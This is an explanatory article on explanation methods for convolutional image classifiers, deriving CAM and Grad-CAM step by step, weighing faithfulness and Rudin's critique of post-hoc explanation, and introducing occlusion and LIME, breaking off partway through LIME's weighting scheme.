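# Post-hoc, model-specific and model-agnostic explanations of convolutional networks: what the labels say about Grad-CAM heatmaps

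## Image classifiers, heatmaps and the two labels

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes, such as "Pomeranian" or "tennis ball". It contains millions of learned numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own. Researchers have therefore built tools that show which parts of an image a given answer depended on. Many of these tools produce a heatmap (also called a saliency map), an overlay that scores each location in the image by its importance to the network's output. Grad-CAM, which dates from 2017, is one of the best known.

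Surveys sort explanation tools with two pairs of labels. "Post-hoc" and "built-in" describe whether the explanation is produced after the model is trained or is part of the model itself. "Model-specific" and "model-agnostic" describe how much the tool depends on the kind of model, though surveys define this dependence differently.

### From pixels to class scores

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network is small by current standards, which makes it easy to follow. Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 96 filters, each a 7-by-7 grid of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the photograph two pixels at a time. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds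 up the products. A large sum means that the image at that position resembles the filter's pattern.

Each filter produces a grid of sums called a feature map. The network sets the negative values to zero, then keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. After some rescaling, the first layer outputs 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values. The maps keep the layout of the photograph, so a value near the top left of a map comes from the top left of the photograph.

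Four more convolutional layers follow, and the grids get smaller as the patterns get more complicated. Zeiler and Fergus projected strong responses back onto the pixels and found that layer 2 responds to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses. Layer 5 ends with 256 feature maps of 6 by 6 values. Each value stands for a block of the photograph about 37 pixels wide, although it is computed from a wider area. A heatmap that starts from these maps is coarse because they have so few values.

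The network then puts the 9,216 values into one list and passes them to fully connected layers, where every value can affect every unit. These layers have no spatial grid. They output one raw number per class, the class score, and a last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class *c*, with score S_c, is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all classes.

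A class's probability can change while its score stays the same. Suppose two classes both score 3, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. If the second class's score drops to 1, the first class's probability rises to 88 per cent. For this reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score to generate images representing a class, and again for their heatmaps.

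### What a gradient heatmap shows, and to whom

Changing one pixel by a tiny amount changes the class score slightly, and the ratio of the score change to the pixel change is the gradient for that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues explained its use with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: S = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values. The size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters to the score S. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear formula approximates it for images very close to the given one, with the gradient as w.

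Simonyan and colleagues' heatmap shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest value across the three colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. The map discards the gradient's sign, so increasing the value of a highlighted pixel could raise or lower the score. The gradient also measures the effect of tiny changes, so the map doesn't show what would happen to the score if the dog were gone. Simonyan and colleagues warned that the map might highlight only the most discriminative part of an object, so it isn't a reliable outline of the object.

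Birchfield (2026) points out in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that pixel-level maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the feature maps of a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. The user then enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image.

Heatmaps have different kinds of users. In Innani, You and colleagues (2026), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a pathologist gets a tumour grade from a model together with a heatmap over the tissue. A developer may use the same kind of map to look for faults. A regulator will probably get less from it, since a heatmap concerns one image and usually one class, and regulators want to know how a system treats people in general. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, discusses such differences between users and doubts that technical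 categories alone can serve all of them. For any of these users, a bright patch over a lung gives a location but doesn't show whether the network responded to an edge, a texture or plain brightness there.

### Post-hoc and built-in explanation

Post-hoc methods such as Grad-CAM explain a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree. Surveys call this approach ante-hoc, intrinsic or built-in explanation. But a decision tree with thousands of branches is about as opaque as a network, and Speith notes that it may need post-hoc tools too.

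Some critics think post-hoc explanation is a mistake in high-stakes work. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation matching the model completely would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. Any post-hoc explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. This argument applies most strongly when the explanation is itself a simplified model. A gradient is an exact property of the network, but a gradient map can still mislead readers who think it shows more than it does.

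Hatherley and colleagues answer that an approximation can still be useful. They cite a study in which teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had heatmaps, compared with the black-box system alone. They also cite work in which explanations made human-AI teams worse, so the benefit depends on conditions that nobody has identified yet.

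The built-in label doesn't guarantee much either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights parts of a language model's input. Researchers had treated the weights as a ready-made explanation, but later studies cast doubt on this.

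### Two definitions of "model-agnostic"

One definition, from Innani and colleagues, is based on the access a method needs. Under it, model-agnostic methods "use only input–output behavior", while model-specific ones draw on gradients, internal values or other parts of the architecture. Someone who can only send images to a vendor's system and read its answers can therefore use only model-agnostic methods.

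The other definition depends on which models a method can interpret. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) call a method model-agnostic if it can interpret any type of black-box model, and model-specific if it works only on a particular type. Speith found the same distinction across the eleven taxonomy papers in his review. One of those papers adds a middle category, "model class-specific", for methods that suit a whole family of models, such as convolutional networks.

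Many authors use "model-agnostic" to mean both that a method works on any model and that it has no access to the model's internals. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) puts both ideas in a single definition, as does *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025). Christoph Molnar's online textbook uses separate terms for them. In its chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, "translucency" is how much a method relies on looking into the model, and "portability" is the range of models on which it works. Combining the two ideas is understandable, because a method with low translucency depends little on how the model is built and so is usually highly portable.

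Defining "model-agnostic" by access and defining it by coverage do not always lead to the same label. RISE, a method from 2018, hides random parts of an image, records the network's output each time, and works out from many trials which parts mattered. It needs only inputs and outputs, so it is model-agnostic by access. Bodria and colleagues, who define the label by coverage, mark RISE as model-specific in their table of image methods, like Grad-CAM. This may be because they list it as a method for images only, though other image-only methods in that table are marked model-agnostic.

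The labels are also confused in the opposite direction. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) classes Integrated Gradients as "model-agnostic" because it treats the model simply as a function, even though the method needs the model's gradients.

### The 2016 case for model-agnostic explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the best-known argument for the agnostic approach in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They had just introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of the input. They used "model-agnostic" to mean treating the model as a black box, which is the access definition, and they expected this to give wide coverage.

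Their first point is freedom of model: if an explanation does not depend on the model's internals, engineers can choose whatever model is most accurate. Their second is freedom of explanation. Some users want only the evidence for a prediction, and others want the evidence against it or want to know what would have happened with a different input. Users also differ in how much detail they tolerate. They mention one user who found 41 rules too many and another who worked patiently through 29,050. An agnostic method can serve all these users without any change to the model.

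The explanation can also represent the input differently from the model. A text classifier may turn words into long, unreadable lists of numbers, but the explanation can still use the words. For images, it can use superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, instead of raw pixel values.

The last two advantages are that a company can replace its model without anyone having to learn to read a new form of explanation, and that a developer choosing between two models can explain both in the same terms. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with two very different classifiers on the sentence "This is not bad." For the neural network, the explanation gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because only the two together made the prediction positive. A reader who looked only at the bars showing these weights could wrongly conclude that "bad" counts as positive on its own.

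They acknowledged several difficulties. A model may be too complex to understand as a whole, and explanations of single predictions may conflict because a flexible model can use the same feature differently in different contexts. For text, they could give an overview by selecting a few representative explanations, but it was unclear how to do this for images. Where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable however good the tool is. A readable model may be the better choice if it is just as accurate. It is also harder to incorporate a user's corrections into a model treated as a black box. Carrillo and colleagues add that running times are long for complex models and that explanations vary with the random sample of inputs.

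The 2016 paper argues against relying on models built to be readable, and it hardly concerns Grad-CAM. Some of the advantages it claims for model-agnostic explanations also apply to Grad-CAM, whose users can keep an accurate network and explain it afterwards. Only the arguments about switching and comparing models count against a method that needs a model's internals, because the next model may not have those internals.

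### Faithfulness and plausibility

Neither label establishes whether an explanation is right. *Transparent AI* (2025) describes model-specific techniques as "generally more precise", but a heatmap made from a network's internals may still misrepresent its computation. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. This may be the worst case, because the judge has no cue to distrust the explanation.

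People cannot tell whether a heatmap is faithful to the network just by looking at it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, that a strange heatmap can mean either that the method failed or that it worked correctly and the network is flawed. For example, a heatmap for a tissue slide might highlight the edge of the glass. A pathologist would dismiss it as nonsense, but the network may really have used the edge, in which case the heatmap is valuable because it exposes the flaw.

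Better user performance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. Likewise, the radiologists' 4.7-point gain is evidence that the heatmaps helped, but it doesn't show whether they were faithful.

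A more direct test is to erase the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and see whether the decision changes. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph of a car and found that the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to text on the car. A map of the strongest internal response would therefore have highlighted the text instead of the region that most affected the output.

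Erasure also has a weakness: it assumes that the parts of an image contribute independently. If a picture shows two dogs, hiding either one may barely change the network's output even if the network used both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with tests that are indirect and reach different conclusions for different tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

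Three questions about a heatmap method need separate answers: what access to the model it requires, which models it runs on, and whether its map shows what the network used.

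## CAM and Grad-CAM: heatmaps made from a network's own feature maps

Grad-CAM developed from an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), and on some networks the two give the same heatmap. CAM is easier to understand because it needs only the network's last feature maps and one set of learned weights.

### CAM: dividing a class score among locations

In the network described earlier, the last feature maps go into fully connected layers, which mix values from all over the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used networks with a simpler ending in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). These networks average each of the last feature maps over all locations, a step called global average pooling, which leaves one number per map. A single linear layer then multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results, using separate weights for each class.

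Write A_k(i,j) for the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z for the number of locations in a map. For the class in question, w_k is the weight of map k, and b is the bias, a constant that the layer adds at the end. The class score is then:

S = Σ_k w_k · [(1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i,j)] + b

The network averages first and applies the weights afterwards. Both steps consist only of additions and multiplications by constants, so they can change places without affecting the result:

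S = (1/Z) Σ_ij [Σ_k w_k A_k(i,j)] + b

The expression in the second pair of square brackets has one value for each location. This grid of values, M(i,j), is the class activation map. The class score is exactly the sum of these values divided by Z, plus the bias. A location with a value of 6 contributed twice as much to the score as one with a value of 3, and a location with a negative value lowered the score.

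In their derivation, Zhou and colleagues summed each feature map instead of averaging it, which removes the constant 1/Z. They also set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. With these two choices, the values in the map add up exactly to the score.

Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

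Averaging also affects what the network learns. If the network instead keeps only the largest value in each feature map, one strong response anywhere is enough to produce a high value. A high average requires strong responses in many places, so Zhou and colleagues expected averaging to make the network respond to more of the object. They trained a version of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, with each method. The two versions classified images about equally well, but the one that used averages was slightly better at locating objects.

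### Why most networks had to be rebuilt for CAM

The derivation works only if the network computes the class score by averaging each of the last feature maps and applying one linear layer. AlexNet and VGG, two popular classifiers of the time, end in several fully connected layers and set negative values to zero between them. Because of that step, the order of the sums can't be swapped, and there is no single weight for each feature map that CAM could use.

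Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced everything after the last convolutional layer in these networks with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, an averaging step and one linear layer. They then trained the modified networks further on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. GoogLeNet already averaged its feature maps, but its last maps had only 7 by 7 values. Zhou and colleagues removed some of its later layers to get maps of 14 by 14 values, which located objects better.

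The rebuilt networks made more mistakes. VGG's top-1 error, the share of images for which its top prediction is wrong, rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. GoogLeNet's rose from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent, and AlexNet's from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent. Adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9 per cent.

For these networks, CAM was not post-hoc. A hospital that used the original VGG and wanted a CAM heatmap would get one from a different network, with different weights and different mistakes. But many later networks, including ResNet and DenseNet, already end in averaging and one linear layer, so CAM leaves them unchanged and is post-hoc for them. The documentation of MONAI, a code library for medical imaging, has examples that run CAM on both ResNet and DenseNet networks. The label "post-hoc" therefore depends on the network as well as the method.

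### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to avoid the rebuilding. Even if a network has no single weight for a feature map, one can calculate how much the class score would change if the values in that map rose slightly. Grad-CAM uses this gradient in place of CAM's weight. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the raw score S for the chosen class, before softmax, and the feature maps A_k at the target layer.
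2. Compute the gradient of S with respect to every value in those feature maps, ∂S/∂A_k(i,j). This takes one backward pass, which can stop at the target layer.
3. Average the gradients over all locations of each map. The result is the channel weight, α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A_k(i,j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add the maps together, location by location.
5. Set negative values to zero, which gives L(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i,j)).
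6. Enlarge this grid to the size of the image. Bilinear interpolation fills in the new values by mixing the nearest old ones in proportion to their distance.
7. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and lay them over the image as colours.

The user chooses the class and the target layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, because its filters respond to complex features such as object parts and its maps still have a spatial layout. As they moved to earlier layers of VGG-16, a VGG network with 16 layers of weights, the heatmaps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse.

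Besides a class score, step 1 can use any output that has a gradient, such as the probability of a caption or the score of an answer to a question. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering model about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part and the heatmap for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

A channel weight roughly summarizes everything the network does after the target layer. Averaging the gradients over all locations discards the differences between them, so the heatmap can highlight places the network did not use. A later method, HiResCAM, avoids this fault.

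### Why Grad-CAM equals CAM on CAM's architecture

Suppose a network ends by averaging the target layer's feature maps and feeding the averages to one linear layer. In the first formula for S above, each value A_k(i,j) appears once, multiplied by w_k/Z, so the gradient of the score with respect to that value is w_k/Z.

This gradient is the same at every location of map k, and averaging it in step 3 changes nothing. The channel weight is therefore α_k = w_k/Z. Step 4 then gives:

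Σ_k α_k A_k(i,j) = (1/Z) Σ_k w_k A_k(i,j) = M(i,j)/Z

Before step 5, Grad-CAM's map is CAM's map divided by the number of locations. Rescaling in step 7 removes this constant because it sets the largest value to 1. If the network sums each feature map over its locations instead of averaging it, as in Zhou and colleagues' notation, there is no such constant, and α_k equals w_k.

The remaining difference is that CAM has no ReLU (rectified linear unit), the step that sets negative values to zero. In a short companion paper also called *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) describe the method as a generalisation of CAM "other than the ReLU".

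### A worked example with four cells

Suppose a network of this kind has only two feature maps, each with 2 by 2 values, and a bias of zero. Map 1 responds to snouts and has a 4 at the top left. Map 2 responds to striped fur and has a 2 at the bottom right. For the class "dog", the weights are 0.5 and -0.25, so snouts raise the class score and stripes lower it.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | After removing negatives |
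|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | -0.5 | 0 |

The averages of the two maps are 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 0.5 × 1 - 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375. The weighted sums at the four locations add up to 1.5, and dividing by four gives 0.375 again. Grad-CAM's channel weights would be a quarter as large, 0.125 and -0.0625, but the rescaled heatmap would be the same.

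**Removing negatives.** Three cells end up at zero. The top right and bottom left cells contain neither pattern, but the bottom right contains stripes, which lowered the score. All three look equally blank on the heatmap, so a blank cell can hide evidence against the class. Removing negatives also raises the average of the cells from 0.375 to 0.5, so it no longer matches the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they wanted to show only what raised the score, and they expected negative values to belong to other objects in the picture. When they kept the negative values and used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects, the error rate rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. So removing them makes sense for someone who wants to find the dog, but a doctor who wonders why a network gave a low score for "tumour" needs the values that step 5 deletes. For such questions, Selvaraju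 and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the gradients, so that the heatmap shows what lowers the score. In the example, the bottom right cell would then light up and the top left would be blank.

**Enlarging.** Interpolation creates values that the network never computed. Enlarging the 2 by 2 heatmap to 3 by 3 cells, with its corners in place, gives the new top middle cell half the value of the top left one, although neither map responded there. VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so one cell of its 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth outline of a coloured patch comes from the interpolation and doesn't trace the edge of anything in the image.

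A coarse grid can also miss thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected this was why a system that learned object outlines from Grad-CAM failed on bicycles. To recover detail, they multiplied the enlarged heatmap by a sharper map of pixel gradients and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. For the class "tiger cat", it shows the stripes, ears and eyes.

The last step, rescaling, removes information about how large the values were. If map 1 held 0.04 at the top left instead of 4, the weighted sum there would drop from 2 to 0.02, and the class score would drop from 0.375 to -0.12. The heatmap would stay the same, because the top left cell would still have the largest value and rescaling would turn it into 1. A bright patch can therefore mean strong evidence or almost none. MONAI's code rescales each heatmap separately, so users cannot compare the strength of evidence in two images by comparing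 the colours.

### How well the heatmaps located objects

The original evidence for both methods came largely from ImageNet's localisation test, in which a system has to name the object and draw a box around it. Both must be right for the answer to count. To get a box from a heatmap, Selvaraju and colleagues kept all locations above 15 per cent of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. Zhou and colleagues did the same with a threshold of 20 per cent. Their networks had been trained only on class names, without any boxes.

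| Heatmap | Network | Localisation error, first guess | Localisation error, five guesses | Classification error, first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16, unchanged | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM | VGG-16, rebuilt | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Pixel gradients | VGG-16, unchanged | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM did slightly better than CAM with one guess per image and slightly worse with five, though these results are now mainly of historical interest. The 59.65 per cent given earlier for Grad-CAM comes from the same test with one view of each image instead of ten.

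Grad-CAM's small lead on the first guess seems to come from the network rather than the heatmap. The unchanged VGG-16 classified 69.6 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 66.6 per cent for the network rebuilt for CAM. Among the correctly classified images, Grad-CAM's box was right for about 62 per cent and CAM's for about 64 per cent. Grad-CAM's advantage was therefore that it could be used without reducing the network's accuracy.

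Good boxes can improve classification. Zhou and colleagues used boxes from CAM to crop photographs of 200 bird species before classifying them, and accuracy rose from 63.0 to 67.8 per cent. Boxes drawn by people gave an accuracy of 70.5 per cent.

But a localisation test doesn't measure faithfulness. If a network relied on something outside the object, like the edge of the glass in the earlier example, a faithful heatmap would fail the test. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness separately by comparing Grad-CAM with the effect of hiding parts of the image.

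### The image that VGG-16 classified as an airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM on an adversarial image, which has been changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. The original photograph showed a dog and a cat, and VGG-16 assigned a probability of 0.40 to "boxer", the dog's breed, and 0.1 to "tiger cat". After the changes, it assigned more than 0.9999 to "airliner", 1.1 × 10^-20 to "boxer" and 6.5 × 10^-17 to "tiger cat". The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat.

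Selvaraju and colleagues took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. Another explanation is that rescaling hid how weak the evidence had become. A heatmap for "boxer" shows how strongly each location supports that class relative to other locations in the same heatmap, so the strongest location looks bright even if it adds little to the score.

The reported probabilities show that the changes to the image affected more than the score for "airliner". Under softmax, the difference between two class scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The score for "boxer" was about 1.4 higher than the score for "tiger cat" before the changes and about 8.7 lower afterwards. This is a relative shift of about 10, which the heatmaps don't show. We can't tell from the probabilities how far either score fell, because a rise in the score for "airliner" would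 also lower both probabilities.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that the values before rescaling are useful. Selvaraju and colleagues made heatmaps for a network's five most likely classes and rejected any class whose heatmap's largest value was below a threshold, a test that a user who sees only the rescaled colours cannot apply. They counted a success when the heatmap's highest point lay on the right object or when they correctly rejected an absent class. Grad-CAM succeeded 70.58 per cent of the time, compared with 60.30 per cent for a rival method.

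Both explanations may be partly right. VGG-16's last feature maps may still have contained patterns typical of dogs and cats, which would be worth knowing. But a heatmap for "boxer" doesn't explain why the network chose "airliner", and the published figure includes no heatmap for "airliner".

### Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation

Because Grad-CAM is post-hoc, it doesn't change the network's accuracy, and the heatmap is about the network people actually use. But being post-hoc doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is faithful to that network.

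Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is not good enough for decisions about bail or medical treatment. Her best-known claim, mentioned earlier, is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". Rudin usually uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent. Users don't know which cases those are, so they can't fully trust any of the explanations.

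Even close agreement would not guarantee a correct explanation, because two models can reach the same answers in different ways. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the first quite accurately by using race. Race would then appear as the reason for a prediction, although the first model never used it. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

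Rudin's argument is weaker against methods like Grad-CAM that don't imitate the model. On CAM's architecture, the map before step 5 divides the class score exactly among locations. It leaves out how the earlier layers produced the feature maps, but what it does show is correct. The argument is stronger for a network like VGG-16, where one averaged gradient per feature map stands in for several layers.

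Rudin also objects to heatmaps in particular, because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky has almost the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the "Siberian husky" heatmap would probably find it convincing, and Rudin criticises researchers for publishing heatmaps only for the correct class.

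CAM and Grad-CAM often give different heatmaps for different classes, as they did for "dome" and "palace". Neither method guarantees this, so it makes sense to also compute a heatmap for a wrong class and compare the two.

Rudin's alternative is a network whose explanation is part of its computation. One such network learns prototypes, which are small pieces of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It measures how much each part of a new photograph resembles each prototype, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities. The user sees the matching pieces side by side, which gives more information than a location alone. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they started from, but the convolutional layers that compute the similarities are still just as hard to interpret.

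### Replies to Rudin

Some philosophers accept that post-hoc explanations are inexact but argue that they can still be useful. Physicists often ignore friction, an idealisation that makes their description false but helps people understand motion. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, and Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, defend explanations of AI by comparing them with such idealisations. Sullivan adds that we must separate useful idealisations from deceptive explanations.

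Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that people who rely on an inexact explanation should know where it departs from the model and test whatever it suggests. In Oh's example, researchers trained networks to tell whether pancreas tissue came from someone with type 2 diabetes, then used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the tissue mattered. This led them to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The distance was significantly smaller in people with diabetes, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex and body mass.

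The researchers in that study got their idea from the heatmaps and their evidence from the measurements. Oh acknowledges that the argument rests on this one case and doesn't yet include a way to measure how inexact an explanation may be. The defence also fits research better than daily practice, because a doctor with one patient and one heatmap can't run a follow-up study.

Hatherley and colleagues compare post-hoc explanations with human ones. Experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons anyway. They also point out that, in the study of lung lesions mentioned earlier, experts who had heatmaps were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The comparison with human experts is limited because a colleague, unlike a heatmap, can answer further questions.

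*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) adds a practical reply. It agrees that readable models can match black boxes on tabular data but doubts that they can on images and sounds, though Rudin's prototype networks are evidence against that doubt. It also notes that some systems already in use cannot be replaced or opened up, so only post-hoc explanations are available for them. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), many built-in explanations besides attention also later turned out to be unfaithful.

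These replies assume that whoever provides the explanation wants it to be accurate. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers cases where the provider's interests conflict with those of the person affected, as when a bank has to justify refusing a loan. The provider can then choose among many possible explanations, and nobody else can detect the choice. With Grad-CAM, a provider could try several target layers and colour scales and show only the most reassuring heatmap. Comparing explanations with idealisations in physics doesn't solve this problem.

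### A network whose feature maps are already Grad-CAM maps

The same heatmap can be both a post-hoc and a built-in explanation, although Rudin's argument treats the two as alternatives. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) introduces a network called FA-CNN in which each of the last feature maps belongs to one class. The version for 100 classes has 600 of these maps, with the first six belonging to the first class, the next six to the second, and so on. The score for a class is the average of all the values in its six maps, so there are no learned weights after the last convolutional layer.

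Farvardin and Chapman prove that Grad-CAM's heatmap for a class is the plain average of that class's feature maps. The proof resembles the one for CAM. If each class has R maps with Z locations each, every value in those maps has a gradient of 1/(R × Z), and every value in the other classes' maps has a gradient of zero. Step 4 of Grad-CAM therefore adds up the R maps and divides by R × Z, which gives their average divided by Z. Step 5 changes nothing, because the network has already removed negative values from its feature maps. Their proof leaves out the division by Z, but rescaling cancels it.

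A user can therefore get the same heatmap either by averaging six feature maps that the network has already computed, which counts as a built-in explanation, or by running Grad-CAM on the trained network, which counts as a post-hoc one. For a photograph of a stork, the two heatmaps from the last layer had a correlation of 1.

The result depends on which output Grad-CAM explains. FA-CNN computes its final outputs by dividing each class's score by the total for all classes. The gradient of a final output would give negative weights to the other classes' maps, so the Grad-CAM heatmap would no longer be a plain average.

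In earlier layers, the averaged feature maps differ from the Grad-CAM heatmaps. FA-CNN limits how much its feature maps can change from one layer to the next. Layer L takes a weighted average of the previous values, with weight 1 - 1/L, and new values squeezed into the range from -1 to 1, with weight 1/L. As a result, the maps for "stork" keep their place in the list through all 24 layers, and a user can follow how they develop. For the stork photograph, the early maps also responded to the grass in the background, but from layer 12 onwards the maps largely agreed with Grad-CAM.

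The design loses little accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes, FA-CNN classified 81.8 per cent of images correctly. ResNet-18, a standard network, reached 77.7 per cent with the same simple training and 83.4 per cent with its usual training.

FA-CNN's heatmap, like Grad-CAM's, cannot show evidence against a class. Farvardin and Chapman tested heatmaps by removing a growing share of each image's pixels, in an order based on the heatmap, and measuring the network's accuracy. When they removed up to 20 per cent of the pixels, RISE and a method that hides one patch at a time did better. Removing pixels in the order based on those methods' heatmaps could even raise accuracy, perhaps because the methods also identify regions that count against a class. With 40 to 60 per cent removed, FA-CNN and Grad-CAM did about as well as RISE.

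FA-CNN is a counterexample to the claim that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because its post-hoc heatmap is identical to its built-in one. The heatmap is faithful in the sense that its values average to the class score, whether a user reads them directly or calculates them from gradients. On VGG-16, the same seven steps produce a heatmap without this property, so its faithfulness has to be tested.

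## Occlusion, LIME and RISE: heatmaps made from inputs and outputs alone

Perturbation methods alter the image, record how the network's output changes and work out from this which parts of the image mattered. Unlike Grad-CAM, they don't need the network's feature maps or gradients.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods as variations on this idea. They differ in how they remove part of the input, which output they track, and how they turn the results into a score for each part.

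To compare the four methods below, let D be the set of d regions that make up an image. For any set S of these regions, v(S) is the model's output, usually the probability of one class, when only the regions in S are visible and a fill value, such as grey, replaces the rest. Each method calculates its scores only from values of v.

### Occlusion: hiding one region at a time

The simplest method hides a single region and measures how far the output drops. The score of region i is:

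a_i = v(D) - v(D without i)

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also recorded the most probable class for each position of the square. When the face was hidden and the ball was visible, the most probable class was "tennis ball".

The user chooses the size of the square and how far it moves each time. When Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) compared occlusion with their own method, RISE, they used a square of 64 by 64 pixels and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 altered images.

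### LIME: fitting a formula to altered copies

LIME hides many regions at once and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, and Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what the public code does by default:

1. Split the image into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, it produced about 60 superpixels per image.
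2. Make 1,000 altered copies. For each copy, toss a coin for every superpixel, and on tails replace the superpixel with its own average colour.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output y_i.
4. Give each copy a weight π_i, which is larger if more superpixels are visible.
5. Fit the formula g(z) = β_0 + Σ_j β_j z_j, where z_j is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The best coefficients minimise Σ_i π_i (y_i - g(z_i))², plus a small penalty for large coefficients.
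6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five of them.

A copy's weight is exp(-(1 - √(1 - t))² / 2ν²), where t is the share of its superpixels that are hidden and ν is set to 0.25. The weight is 0.98 with a tenth of the superpixels hidden, 0.50 with half hidden and 0.02 with nine tenths hidden.

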